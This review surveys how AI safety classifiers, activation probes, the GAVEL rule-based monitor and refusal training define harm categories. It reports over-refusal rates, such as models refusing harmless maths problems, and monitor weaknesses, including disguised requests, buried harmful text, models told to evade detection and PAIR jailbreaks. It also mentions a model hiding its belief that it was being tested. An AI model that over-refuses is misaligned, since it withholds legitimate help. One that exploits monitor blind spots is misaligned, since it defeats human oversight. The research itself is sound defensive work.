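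Another approach is to train the classifier to identify the user's intent before it decides. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, collected human descriptions of the user's intent for 1,275 difficult prompts and trained models to write such a description before giving a verdict. *DT-Guard* (2026) trains its classifier to identify intent, then the risk category, then the safety level, but the classifier doesn't write out this reasoning when it runs.

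Ferrao and colleagues compared two models that stated the intent, only one of which was rewarded in training for stating it accurately. The reward raised average F1 across five benchmarks from 0.818 to 0.836. The best existing classifier they tested scored 0.809. The gain was largest on ToxicChat and XSTest, while F1 fell slightly on two others. These benchmarks didn't hold intent fixed while changing the wording, so the F1 scores can't be compared directly with the recall figures above.

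A classifier can state a request's intent and still give a verdict that doesn't follow from it. The simplest version of the classifier sometimes described a harmless aim correctly but still called the request harmful, apparently because of keywords in the request. It also misstated the intent of some requests because it took their cover stories at face value. About 30% of its errors remained under all three of the more elaborate training methods. These errors included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests with harm-related words.

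## Choosing categories for monitors that read a model's activations

An activation monitor can miss reworded requests even though it reads the model's internal state instead of the user's words. In Karne's study, the probes flagged fewer than half of the indirect requests. A probe learns its category from labelled examples, as a text classifier does, so it can learn a different category from the one the developer intended.

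### How a probe learns the topic instead of the misuse

Kramár and colleagues train a probe for cyber misuse in roughly four steps:

1. Collect requests and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. Run every request through the model and save the activations from one layer near the middle.
3. Adjust the probe's weights until harmful requests score close to 1 and harmless ones close to 0. The penalty is −log(score) for a harmful request and −log(1 − score) for a harmless one, so confident mistakes cost the most.
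4. Choose a threshold using a separate set of labelled requests.

The labels are the probe's only definition of misuse, so anything that separates the two sets of examples will reduce the penalty. Suppose a request produces only two activations. The first is 3 if the subject is hacking and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the person means harm and 0 otherwise. The developer trains the probe on attack requests, which give (3, 1), and on ordinary chat, which gives (0, 0).

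If the weights start at zero, training raises them in the ratio 3 to 1, because larger activations lead to larger adjustments. With weights of 3 and 1, an attack scores 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10, ordinary chat scores 0, and the boundary settles halfway between, at 5. A student's question about how hackers broke into a company has activations (3, 0) and scores 9. That is above the boundary, so the probe flags the question even though it made no mistakes in training.

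Adding many such questions as hard negatives would correct this, and with enough training the probe would rely on the second activation alone. But a real model has thousands of activations, and there may be no clean signal of harmful intent for the probe to use.

The GAVEL paper by Rozenfeld and colleagues tests Legilimens, an existing monitor that behaves much like the first version of this probe. Legilimens reads the activations of Llama 2 and was trained on 9,000 harmful and 9,000 harmless dialogues. It caught nearly all the harmful test conversations and flagged almost no ordinary ones. But it also flagged about 70% of harmless conversations on closely related subjects, which a developer who measured false alarms only on ordinary chat would have missed.

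Other researchers have found similar problems. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that mainly detect keywords, most of which flagged a harmless discussion of game strategy. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) trained probes on broad sets of harmful and harmless requests, then tested them on pairs that share a topic but differ in the action requested. Its subtitle calls such probes "risk detectors, not context adjudicators". *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) warns that even a monitor with an AUC of 0.998 may not be identifying malicious content.

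### GAVEL's 23 elements

GAVEL, which Rozenfeld and colleagues introduced in January 2026, detects small parts of the model's behaviour, called cognitive elements, and uses written rules to combine them. It doesn't train a detector for broader categories such as phishing or racism.

| Group | Elements |
|---|---|
| Instructions to the user | Buy; click or enter; download or install; go somewhere; grant or approve; provide or give; send or transfer |
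| Tasks | Create content; build trust; write queries in SQL, the database language |
| Behaviour | Engage emotionally; threaten; spread hate speech; masquerade as human; agree excessively; endorse conspiracies |
| Topics | Taxation; incorrect SQL syntax; electoral politics; personal information; payment tools; LGBTQ+; ethnic or racial identity |

Most of these are harmless on their own. A shop's chatbot mentions payment tools all day, and a tax adviser's discusses taxation.

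To build a detector for threats, the developer first collects a few hundred short threatening sentences, such as "You will regret this unless you pay me." Running these sentences through the model produced activations that only weakly matched the element, in this case making threats. GAVEL therefore instructs the model to think about making threats while revising each sentence, and records the activations as the model writes the revision. This made elements easier to classify than recording activations on the original sentences or asking for a revision without naming the element.

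The activations come from the model's middle and later layers, specifically from the attention mechanism, which carries information between tokens. A small neural network reads them five tokens at a time and estimates the probability of each of the 23 elements, several of which can be present at once. Each training example is labeled with only one element, but the detector still found overlapping elements in more than half of the test dialogues.

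GAVEL marks an element as present if it appears anywhere in a chosen stretch of the conversation, usually the whole conversation in the experiments. Rules then combine the elements with AND, OR and NOT. The detectors need retraining for each new model, but the sentences and the rules are text, so companies can share them.

### The phishing rule at work

A phishing message tricks people into revealing information or clicking on a malicious link. GAVEL's rule for it is:

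create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

The table applies this to three invented conversations, assuming that the detectors follow the elements' definitions.

| What the model does | Create content | Click or enter | Provide or give | Personal information | Rule fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an email, supposedly from a bank, telling customers to follow a link and enter their card number | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
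| Explains how to recognise such an email | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Writes a newsletter asking members of a book club to click a link and vote | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The first two results are what a developer would want. A detector for the topic of phishing might flag both conversations, but the rule doesn't flag the second because the model is explaining something and isn't writing a message for the user to send.

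The third conversation is a false alarm that better detectors wouldn't prevent, because the rule contains nothing about deception. GAVEL has an element for building false trust, which a developer could also require. The monitor would then stop flagging the newsletter, but it might also miss a phishing message that just says a parcel is waiting and gives a link.

The rule also ignores when the elements occur. If the model writes a poem at the start of a long conversation and later tells the user which button to click in a settings menu, the phishing rule fires. A shorter window would prevent this but could miss a scam that develops slowly.

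A readable rule is easier to check than a list of weights, but someone still has to check it. For example, the paper's plain-language version of the phishing rule uses "grant" where the formula uses "provide".

### How to choose the elements

Rozenfeld and colleagues recommend working from the top down. The developer first picks one concrete misuse, such as automating a financial scam over the phone, rather than an umbrella category such as all phone scams. The developer then names a few elements that this misuse involves and writes the rule that joins them.

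The rules become unwieldy if the elements are too narrow, for example if every variety of hate speech needs its own element. Elements that are too broad cause the same false positives as generic misuse categories.

For dangerous-pathogen work, this procedure might start from a request to make a particular kind of virus spread more easily. The rule could join the elements "gives laboratory instructions", "dangerous pathogen" and "increases transmissibility" with AND. Giving every virus its own element would make the rule very long, while replacing "dangerous pathogen" with "biology" would make it fire on ordinary research far more often.

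The advice comes from the researchers' experience. They didn't compare broader and narrower elements on the same misuse, so they haven't measured how quickly performance drops when elements are too broad or too narrow. They also released a tool that uses language models to propose elements and rules from a description. Its rules caught 76% of phishing examples from an outside dataset and 91% to 98% of examples in three other tests. The paper doesn't report false positive rates for those tests, so it isn't clear whether the tool's elements and rules were at a sensible level of abstraction or very broad.

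### GAVEL against one label per misuse

The main experiment used Mistral-7B, an open model, and nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racism, election propaganda and romance scams. For each kind, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 harmful conversations and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. The harmless set for racism, for instance, contains cultural and historical questions about ethnic groups. The researchers set aside 50 of the harmful conversations for each kind to choose thresholds.

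The closest competitor to GAVEL was a classifier that reads the same kind of activations but has one label for each misuse. The researchers also tested both on 1,000 ordinary conversations from two public collections, UltraChat and DialogSum.

| | One label per misuse | GAVEL |
|---|---|---|
| Average AUC | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Related harmless dialogues flagged, phishing | 35% | 0% |
| Related harmless dialogues flagged, elections | 12% | 2% |
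| Related harmless dialogues flagged, average of nine | 7% | Under 1% |
| UltraChat conversations flagged | 3% | 8.8% |
| DialogSum conversations flagged | 0% | 0.8% |

GAVEL clearly raises fewer false alarms than its competitor on the closely related dialogues. Average recall was a little over 90% for both systems, so GAVEL didn't achieve this by flagging less of everything. But phishing accounts for more than half of the competitor's false alarms. Over the other eight misuses, the competitor flagged an average of 3.5% of these dialogues.

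GAVEL did worse on ordinary conversation, flagging almost three times as many UltraChat conversations as the classifier it was meant to improve on. If the average rate for related dialogues and the UltraChat rates held in practice, GAVEL would raise fewer false alarms overall only if nearly half of a product's harmless traffic were closely related to one of the nine misuses, and few products have traffic like that. At a false alarm rate of 8.8%, a service with 10,000 harmless conversations a day would have 880 false alarms to deal with.

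The paper doesn't break the 8.8% down by rule. Some of it probably comes from writing requests, because "create content" appears in four of the nine rules. Another likely cause is that GAVEL trains on no harmless data, which the researchers present as an advantage because it saves effort. Every training example contains one of the 23 elements, so the detector gets little training in recognising text that contains none.

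### Was the comparison fair?

The competing classifier had a similar limitation. The paper describes a single classifier, trained on 1,000 harmful dialogues for each of the nine misuses, and lists no harmless dialogues. The classifier learned to tell phishing from SQL injection and romance scams, but not from an honest email. A harmless conversation about emails looks more like phishing than like any of the other eight misuses, which could explain the 35%.

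A fairer test would also train this classifier on some of the closely related harmless dialogues and set both systems to flag the same share of ordinary conversations. If the 35% then fell to a few percent, the main problem would have been the lack of those dialogues in training, and the developer wouldn't need 23 elements to fix it.

The data are also synthetic. GPT-4.1 wrote the harmful and harmless conversations and the sentences used to train the elements, so GAVEL may benefit from their consistent style. GAVEL's false positive rate for e-commerce scams varies within the paper, from 0% in the main comparison to 4% in a later one and 14% in a test of which activations to use.

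### A broad rule made of narrow elements

GAVEL's rule for election propaganda has only two parts:

create content AND electoral politics

The second element covers elections, parties, candidates, campaigns and partisan views, so the rule describes nearly all political writing, including a teacher's handout on how votes are counted. A company that wants its model to write nothing about politics could reasonably use this rule, but it is too broad to be a rule about propaganda.

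One of the paper's tests supports this reading. The researchers asked GPT-4 to find election propaganda in the text of the conversations. When given the definitions behind GAVEL's rules, GPT-4 flagged 30% of the harmless election dialogues. Without them, it flagged none, but its recall fell from 85% to 66%. GAVEL flagged about 1% of the harmless dialogues in this test. The most likely explanation is that GAVEL's detectors respond to something narrower than the written elements, perhaps because the harmless dialogues contain little of the kind of writing used to train the "create content" detector. If so, an auditor who read only the rule would misunderstand what the monitor blocks.

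The e-commerce rule has a similar weakness. It fires when the model mentions personal information and payment tools and also tells the user to do something, such as send or provide an item. This describes real customer-service agents as well as fake ones.

### What combining elements can repair

Combining elements works best against random mistakes by the detectors. Suppose the detector for each element gives a false positive in 5% of harmless conversations, independently of the others. At least one of the three alternatives in the phishing rule would then be falsely detected in about 14% of these conversations, but both "create content" and at least one alternative would be falsely detected in only about 0.7%.

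The benefit shrinks if the detectors make mistakes on the same inputs. It disappears when the elements really are present, as in the newsletter, because the detectors are then correct. Each additional requirement also lowers recall. A rule that requires three elements, each detected 95% of the time, catches about 86% of the misuse if the misses are independent. Sharing elements between rules adds another risk, because anyone who found a way to hide "create content" from its detector would disable all four rules that require it.

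Sharing also helps developers cover a new misuse, because they can combine existing elements with a few new ones. To detect a model that secretly promotes a medical service while claiming to give neutral advice, the researchers wrote a rule requiring healthcare, either deception or promotion, and either trust-building or role play. GAVEL caught 73% of these conversations and flagged 1% of harmless ones. GPT-4, which read only the text, caught 24% and flagged no harmless ones.

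GAVEL also held up well when the researchers buried harmful text in harmless chatter. GPT-4's recall fell from 98% to 55% on phishing and from 96% to zero on tax scams, while GAVEL's hardly changed. GAVEL's window partly explains this. If an element counts as present once it has appeared anywhere in the conversation, adding chatter can't remove it. Chatter could add false alarms, but this test didn't measure them. When the researchers told the model to achieve its aim without being detected, GAVEL's recall fell from 86% to 71% on tax scams but stayed above 95% on most other misuses. They left attacks on the elements themselves for later work.

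### Google's single cyber category

Kramár and colleagues instead gave their Gemini probe one broad category, cyber misuse, and relied on the training data to keep the probe from flagging ordinary security work. Cybersecurity experts wrote or selected harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax happened. The team also generated conversations that develop over several turns, as an attack might, but never become malicious.

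The table compares the team's selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text with a prompt to detect misuse.

| Test requests | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts | Flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | Flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | Flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short attack requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
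| Attacks developed over several turns | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Attacks rewritten as part of a story | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The probe flags security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, so training on hard negatives hasn't removed the effect of topic. But a full language model has the same difficulty, which suggests that the two kinds of request really are hard to separate. The 11.5% is also imprecise, because the test probably had only 61 conversations, of which the probe flagged seven. Every result in that column of the paper is a multiple of 1/61.

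Google chose the probe's threshold by giving the false positive rate on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of the miss rate. If one request in 10,000 is an attack, this weighting implies that a miss is about 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, because a one-point rise in the false positive rate affects about 10,000 times as many requests as a one-point rise in the miss rate.

False alarms on security questions have a much lower weight because the team considers some of them acceptable. But they had no influence on the threshold, since the data used to choose it contained no hard negatives. A developer whose users are mostly security professionals should include hard negatives in that data.

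The largest improvement came from changing how the probe combines its scores, not from changing the categories. A simple linear probe averages its scores over the whole prompt, so a short attack request hidden in 900,000 tokens of code barely changes the average. That probe missed 99% of such attacks. The selected probe, which averages over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest result, missed 3%. A developer who saw only the 99% miss rate might have concluded that the category was too narrow and collected more kinds of attack, which wouldn't have helped.

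Google didn't try dividing cyber misuse into smaller categories, and the GAVEL paper doesn't include a classifier trained on hard negatives, so the two studies can't show which approach is better. On ordinary traffic, Google's broad category with carefully chosen training data had a false positive rate of 0.7%, compared with 8.8% for GAVEL's smaller categories, but the studies used different prompts. In some tests, Google also sent uncertain cases to a larger model, which reduced errors further.

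Even a well-trained probe may add little to the model's own refusals. Mishra and colleagues found that such monitors worked no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false alarm rate.

### Naming the category in the prompt

*Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) defines the category partly in words. It adds an instruction to classify the request before the probe reads the activations, much as GAVEL names an element while collecting its training data. The instruction helped the probe rank malicious requests above harmless ones even when it included no meaningful criterion. Including the real criterion made the probe more precise at the low false positive rates a deployed monitor needs.

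These results come from benchmarks that were not used to train the probe. But wording tailored to a single benchmark did worse on other kinds of request, so wording can also be too narrow for this method. The paper suggests searching for wording that describes broad families of attack.

### Features that no one chose

So far the developer has decided what the monitor should look for. A sparse autoencoder works in the opposite direction. It is a second model that learns to rebuild each activation from a large set of learned patterns, called features, while using only a few at a time:

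activation ≈ c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here c is a constant, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f shows how strongly that feature is present. Most f values are zero. People or another language model then name each feature by reading the passages where it is strongest.

The developer decides how many features to allow, which affects how fine they are, but where the divisions fall depends on what helps to rebuild the activations. The result might include separate features for two formats of DNA sequence but none for making a virus more transmissible. Rozenfeld and colleagues give this and the cost of training an autoencoder as reasons for defining elements by hand.

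The length of text also matters, because most features describe a single token while phishing involves a whole message. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes early work on autoencoders trained on activations averaged over a whole turn of conversation.

Some researchers doubt that the autoencoder is necessary. The usual argument for it is that a network packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons, its basic computing units, and the autoencoder has to separate them. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the classic evidence for this packing and that most neurons are understandable as they are.

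*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested single neurons as detectors, choosing them without labelled examples by matching their descriptions to a kind of harm. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. They are therefore useful when a developer has no data yet for a new category. Once there are a few hundred good examples, training a probe is probably worth the effort.

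*GateWatch* (2026) builds monitors from readable Boolean circuits, which resemble GAVEL's rules, and avoids computing every autoencoder feature while the model runs. In one of its examples, the best ordinary probe was more accurate but gave no readable rule. The researchers also ran 1,000 of their monitors at once to check that they wouldn't slow the model down. But false positives, rather than speed, may limit the number of categories, because if 1,000 monitors share a permitted false positive rate of 1%, each is allowed only 0.001%.

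### Turning activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a newer method that doesn't need a list of categories in advance. The method trains two copies of a language model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies for how closely the rebuilt activation matches the original.

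For a request about viruses, such a description could mention the subject, the user's apparent profession or the model's suspicion that the request is a test. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so. An auditor with a fixed list of harms could easily have missed these cases.

The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. The researchers found that descriptions became more informative as training went on, and they checked their main findings by other methods. The reward also depends on rebuilding the whole activation, which is a problem for monitoring. If harmful intent makes up only a small part of the activation, a description could omit the intent and still score well.

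Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic sees a more urgent need for monitors that read activations, because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Monitors that read only a model's output and written reasoning may therefore miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without visible reasoning. The interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards tools that can help with safety within about 18 months.

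A monitor based on written descriptions of activations would still need a rule for when to raise an alarm. For example, the developer would have to decide whether the description "the user is asking about viral transmission" is enough to block the answer. The developer can change that rule without retraining a probe, but a rule that flags every mention of viruses will still block the virology student's questions.

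## What refusal training teaches beyond its own categories

Refusal training changes the model itself, so it can affect requests far outside the category in the training data. Researchers have found both welcome and unwelcome effects of this kind. For example, a model trained to refuse help with harassment might start refusing help with chemical weapons, but it might also refuse to draft a stern letter to a landlord.

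### From harassment to chemical weapons

In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how far safety training on one category carries over to another. They first trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, to be helpful without teaching it to refuse anything. They then trained copies of it on 1,000 examples each, half ordinary requests and half harmful prompts with safe answers. In each narrow training set, the harmful prompts were either all about harassment or all about illegal acts. The broad control set covered the usual range of harms, including weapons, cybercrime and misinformation.

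The safe answers included reasons. To produce them, the helpful-only model answered each prompt, and a much larger model then criticised the answer and rewrote it to fit a short written constitution. The researchers used four constitutions, based on consequences, duties, virtues and deference to humans. One prompt was a request for ways to ruin a co-worker's reputation. The reason for refusing in the duty-based answer is that every person has dignity and rights, while the reason in the consequence-based answer is that the plan would hurt the colleague and the whole team.

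The researchers used chemical and biological prompts to test the models trained on harassment, and misinformation prompts to test the models trained on illegal acts. To keep the test categories out of the training data, they had two language models check 700 candidate prompts for each narrow training set. They removed two harassment prompts that had chemical or biological content and found no misinformation in the prompts about illegal acts.

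Before any safety training, the model gave harmful answers to 98% of the chemical and biological prompts and 91% of the misinformation prompts. The table shows the rates afterwards.

| Constitution | Chemical and biological, harassment training | Chemical and biological, broad training | Misinformation, illegal-acts training | Misinformation, broad training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtues | 44% | 9% | 13% | 4% |
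| Deference to humans | 44% | 11% | 29% | 24% |
| Consequences | 32% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Duties | 37% | 8% | 15% | 3% |

Training on harassment alone achieved 60% to 78% of broad training's reduction in harmful answers on chemical and biological prompts, and 78% to 93% on prompts about illegal acts and misinformation. That is a lot of transfer between subjects with little in common, but far too little for a developer to rely on, because the harassment-trained models still gave harmful chemical and biological answers two to five times as often as the broadly trained ones.

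The models trained on prompts about illegal acts did much better on the chemical and biological prompts, giving harmful answers to only 5% to 14% of them. However, the researchers had screened that training set only for misinformation, so some of its prompts may have covered chemical or biological subjects directly. The chemical and biological category is also loosely defined. The paper's example, a question about where to buy party drugs, is as much about crime as chemistry.

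A bigger gap is that Del Pinal and colleagues didn't measure over-refusal. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on their harmful prompts. The 500 ordinary examples in each training set make that unlikely, but some of the transfer could still come from general caution that affects harmless questions too.

The researchers also asked the models whether they would endorse 360 statements about ethics, none of which resembled the training prompts. The harassment-trained model with the duty-based constitution agreed with 96% of the statements typical of duty-based ethics, up from 63% before safety training. The harassment-trained model with the consequence-based constitution agreed with only 32% of them. So 500 answers about harassment had taught the models much of a moral theory, or at least its vocabulary. The reasons in the answers may have helped the refusals spread to other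 categories, but the experiment had no comparison group trained on refusals without reasons.

### One mechanism for several harms

Refusals might spread partly because a model uses some of the same internal machinery for different kinds of harm. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested for shared machinery by removing some of a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. They collected harmful answers of one type, such as malware, and estimated how much each weight contributed to them. They then set the most important weights to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks. In the main experiments, they removed about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

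Removing the weights identified using malware prompts also sharply reduced the model's ability to produce hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. The researchers had left out prompts that belonged to both the training and test categories, such as requests for malware that steals personal data. The weights for malware overlapped substantially with those for physical harm, while the weights for harmful answers hardly overlapped with those for trivia questions.

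A taxonomy can therefore separate malware from hate speech more sharply than the model does. But this doesn't prove that refusals have to spread across categories, because Orgad and colleagues found that refusing a harmful request depends on largely different weights from fulfilling it. The models had also had safety training on many kinds of harm, and the weights behind harmful answers became easier to separate from the rest during that training. A model trained to refuse only one category might be organised differently.

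### Harmless content that becomes a cue for refusal

Xue and colleagues studied the unwelcome kind of spread, in which a model learns to refuse harmless requests. In the filing-cabinet experiment described earlier, they removed the harmful part of each harmful training request and kept the harmless remainder, which they call a refusal trigger. The trained model still refused 71% of these triggers. To test how far the effect reaches, they had GPT-4o rewrite each trigger at three increasing distances from the original.

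They also varied how much the refusals counted in training. The total penalty that training tries to reduce was

α × penalty on refusals + (1 − α) × penalty on harmless answers

When α is 1, the model learns only from refusals, and when α is 0.2, answers to harmless requests have four times the weight of refusals. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the Llama 3 model refused.

| Version | Example | Before training | α = 0.2 | α = 1 |
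|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | Getting documents from an office filing cabinet legally and securely | 4% | 71% | 100% |
| Level 1: same content, new words | The same request, reworded | 3% | 71% | 100% |
| Level 2: may drop one detail | The same request without "legally" | 3% | 64% | 100% |
| Level 3: may drop any details | Safely obtaining documents from an office | 2% | 45% | 96% |

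Rewording the requests made almost no difference to the refusals, so the model hadn't simply memorised phrases. It had learned to refuse the harmless activity itself. This result doesn't fit the common claim that narrow categories follow the wording of their examples too closely.

The remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers. Xue and colleagues paired 248 triggers with helpful answers and used them in place of about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The next table shows the results for Llama 3.

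| Test | Before refusal training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conversations refused (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Harmless but alarming prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful prompts answered (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples were far more effective than a general set almost 90 times as large, though models trained on them answered a few more harmful prompts. The paper says they bring refusals below the original level, but Llama 3 refused more prompts on all five harmless tests than it had before training. It still refused 59% of the OR-Bench prompts, which is a serious failure.

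How often the model refuses ordinary conversations depends heavily on how closely the harmless training examples match the harmful ones. When trained on the Level 2 versions, which could leave out one detail, the model refused 55% of ordinary conversations, almost as many as with the general examples. It also answered fewer harmful prompts, 3% instead of 8%. The imbalance resembles one-sided wording in classifier data, but here the one-sided feature is an activity, such as fetching documents from an office.

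A model that refuses 96% of school maths problems has clearly had unusually clumsy training. With reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of having it copy set refusals, Llama 3 refused none of the maths problems and 7% of the ordinary conversations, even with the general examples. It still refused 98% of the OR-Bench prompts, and the matched examples reduced that to 57%. The training method explains some of the over-refusal, but not the refusals of harmless requests close to the boundary. These rates are approximate because Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

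### Teaching refusal with sorted examples

A developer can try to control this spread by changing the training examples, as Xue and colleagues did, or by changing what the model learns from them. The simplest approach trains the model on harmful prompts from each category paired with refusals, so the model never sees the policy and has to infer it.

Training a model on bare refusals needs little data and works well on openly malicious prompts. Yuan and colleagues think a strict choice between answering and refusing suited early models that couldn't reason about a request. This training can also help a model resist disguised requests. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained Deepthought-8B, a small reasoning model, on 500 harmful prompts paired with one standard refusal. The success rate of attacks that misrepresent the purpose of a request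 fell from 49% to 6%, but the model also became much less helpful on XSTest's harmless prompts.

An experiment in *Think Before Refusal* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the categories aren't the main reason for that loss. The researchers trained 15 models on 1,800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. In one version, the model learned to give a standard refusal. In another, GPT-4 wrote a short explanation before each refusal, so the model learned to consider the request before turning it down. LLaMA-2-70B answered 64% of XSTest's harmless prompts after the first kind of training and 96% after the second. It answered almost none of the harmful prompts in either case.

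Both versions used the same requests, and therefore the same categories. A developer with a similar over-refusal problem could add explanations without changing the categories. The result is among the clearest evidence that breadth alone doesn't explain over-refusal, although it comes from research models with very small safety datasets.

### Written rules for each category

Instead of leaving the model to infer the policy, a developer can teach it the text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series reasoning models:

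1. OpenAI starts with a model trained to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It shows the model a safety-related prompt together with the written policy for that prompt's category. The model reasons about the policy and answers.
3. A grader model filters out poor examples. OpenAI removes the policy text from the rest and trains the model on the prompt, the reasoning and the answer.
4. In a final round of reinforcement learning, a grader that can see the policy scores the model's answers.

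The finished model has to recall the relevant rule itself. OpenAI argues that a model trained only on labelled examples has to infer the rule behind them, which wastes data and leads to badly placed boundaries. It reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models at avoiding harmful answers, and more permissive with harmless prompts. It also reports that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. But o1 differed from those models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the rules contributed.

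The main objection to long rules is that they can make a model rigid. Jin and colleagues give the example of an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website that the class hosts. A model following a rule against generating cyberattacks would probably refuse, even though nobody would be harmed. They suggest adding worked cases, much as courts use precedents alongside statutes.

To test this, they wrote rules for 12 categories of harm and put them all in the prompt. The table shows how often PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, succeeded.

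| Model | No safety instructions | Detailed rules | Brief rules with worked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 44% | 78% | 72% |
| Llama 3 70B | 34% | 59% | 55% |
| Deepthought-8B | 84% | 56% | 48% |

Detailed rules helped the reasoning model and hurt the other two, and made all three less helpful on harmless XSTest prompts. Jin and colleagues think the models concentrated on the listed hazards and neglected others. If so, narrow categories do produce narrow behaviour in this case. The explanation is plausible but not well established, because Jin and colleagues only illustrate it with individual examples of the models' reasoning.

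The results are weaker evidence against OpenAI's method than they may seem, because putting rules in a prompt isn't the same as training on them. Training on the rules lowered PAIR's success rate slightly, from 44% to 38% for Llama 3 8B and from 84% to 80% for Deepthought-8B. Training on cases lowered it more, to 30% and 79%. This training was much weaker than OpenAI's, since it used only 500 examples and no reinforcement learning.

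In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the method works well for ordinary refusals but wouldn't rely on it as the main way to align more capable models, because it helps only if the rules capture what people want. A reader's comment under the essay adds that a rule against causing some harm doesn't settle what to do about an action with a small chance of causing it. The developer still has to weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of a false block.

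### Reasons instead of rules

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 mostly explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas the previous version listed separate principles. It keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Anthropic argues that good judgment adapts better to new situations than rules do. It also argues that training a model to follow a rule rigidly, even where the rule serves no purpose, could teach the model something bad about its own character, which is the kind of spread described above.

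The constitution sets out values and contains no measurements of over-refusal. The nearest experimental evidence is the 64% and 96% that Si and colleagues report, but their explanations were short notes on individual requests, not a general account of good behaviour.

Judgment is harder to check than compliance with a rule, and different reasons can lead to different behaviour. In the experiment by Del Pinal and colleagues, the model trained to defer to humans gave harmful answers to 24% of the misinformation prompts even after broad training, compared with 3% to 5% for the other three models. The virtue-based constitution gave the safest model after broad training, but the consequence-based one did best after training on harassment alone. A developer can't assume that the reasons that work best on familiar categories will work best on new ones.

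### Scoring the answer instead of the request

OpenAI's safe-completions method judges the answer rather than the request, and sets the reward by multiplying the answer's helpfulness by its safety. Suppose a student asks a harmless question about how viruses spread. A full answer might score 1 for both helpfulness and safety, earning a reward of 1. A bare, unnecessary refusal would be equally safe but might score only 0.1 for helpfulness, which would reduce the reward to 0.1.

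The method still sorts prompts into categories, such as illicit wrongdoing or privacy, and each category has a written policy for judging answers. Under OpenAI's earlier policy on wrongdoing, the test was whether the user seemed to want instructions. The test is now whether the answer would make harm materially easier. A model may therefore outline the methods that car thieves commonly use, but not explain how to carry them out. If the user openly says they want to cause harm, the model should refuse even the outline.

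Yuan and colleagues compared safe-completion training with refusal training on two otherwise similar models, using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic. Safe-completion training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and kept safety about the same on other prompts. On 620 prompts related to dangerous biology, safety was the same and helpfulness rose by about half a point on a four-point scale. In a separate comparison, human reviewers found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other model's 30% of the time.

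Helpfulness rose most, by more than a point, on malicious prompts, where the refusal-trained model had usually been right not to comply. The gain came from explaining the risks or suggesting a safe alternative. Helpfulness rose only a little on harmless prompts, where any refusal is a mistake. The method clearly makes refusals more useful. The evidence that it makes unnecessary refusals rarer is weaker, and these figures don't measure the rate of over-refusal.

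The main risk is that a partial answer reveals too much. The safe-completion model did slightly worse than the refusal-trained one on malicious requests about wrongdoing, although Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were mostly minor. The method also depends on a grader that can recognise dangerous detail, which is harder in virology than in car theft. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious version, in which the model refuses the same requests as before and only the wording of its refusals changes.

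### How far narrow training stays narrow

A category in the training data mainly determines where refusal is strongest, and does not reliably predict where refusal stops. To keep refusal narrow, a developer also has to show the model what to answer just outside the category. For dangerous-pathogen work, that means pairing a refused request to make a virus spread more easily with an answered question about how the same virus spreads. General virology questions may be too distant to help, because the benefit disappeared quickly when Xue and colleagues used looser matches.

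Refusal training transfers only partially between harms, so developers still need to train on every dangerous category they know of. A model trained to refuse harassment requests might also refuse most requests about chemical weapons, but answering even a few of those would be unacceptable. Transfer is more useful as a backstop for harms that nobody thought to list.

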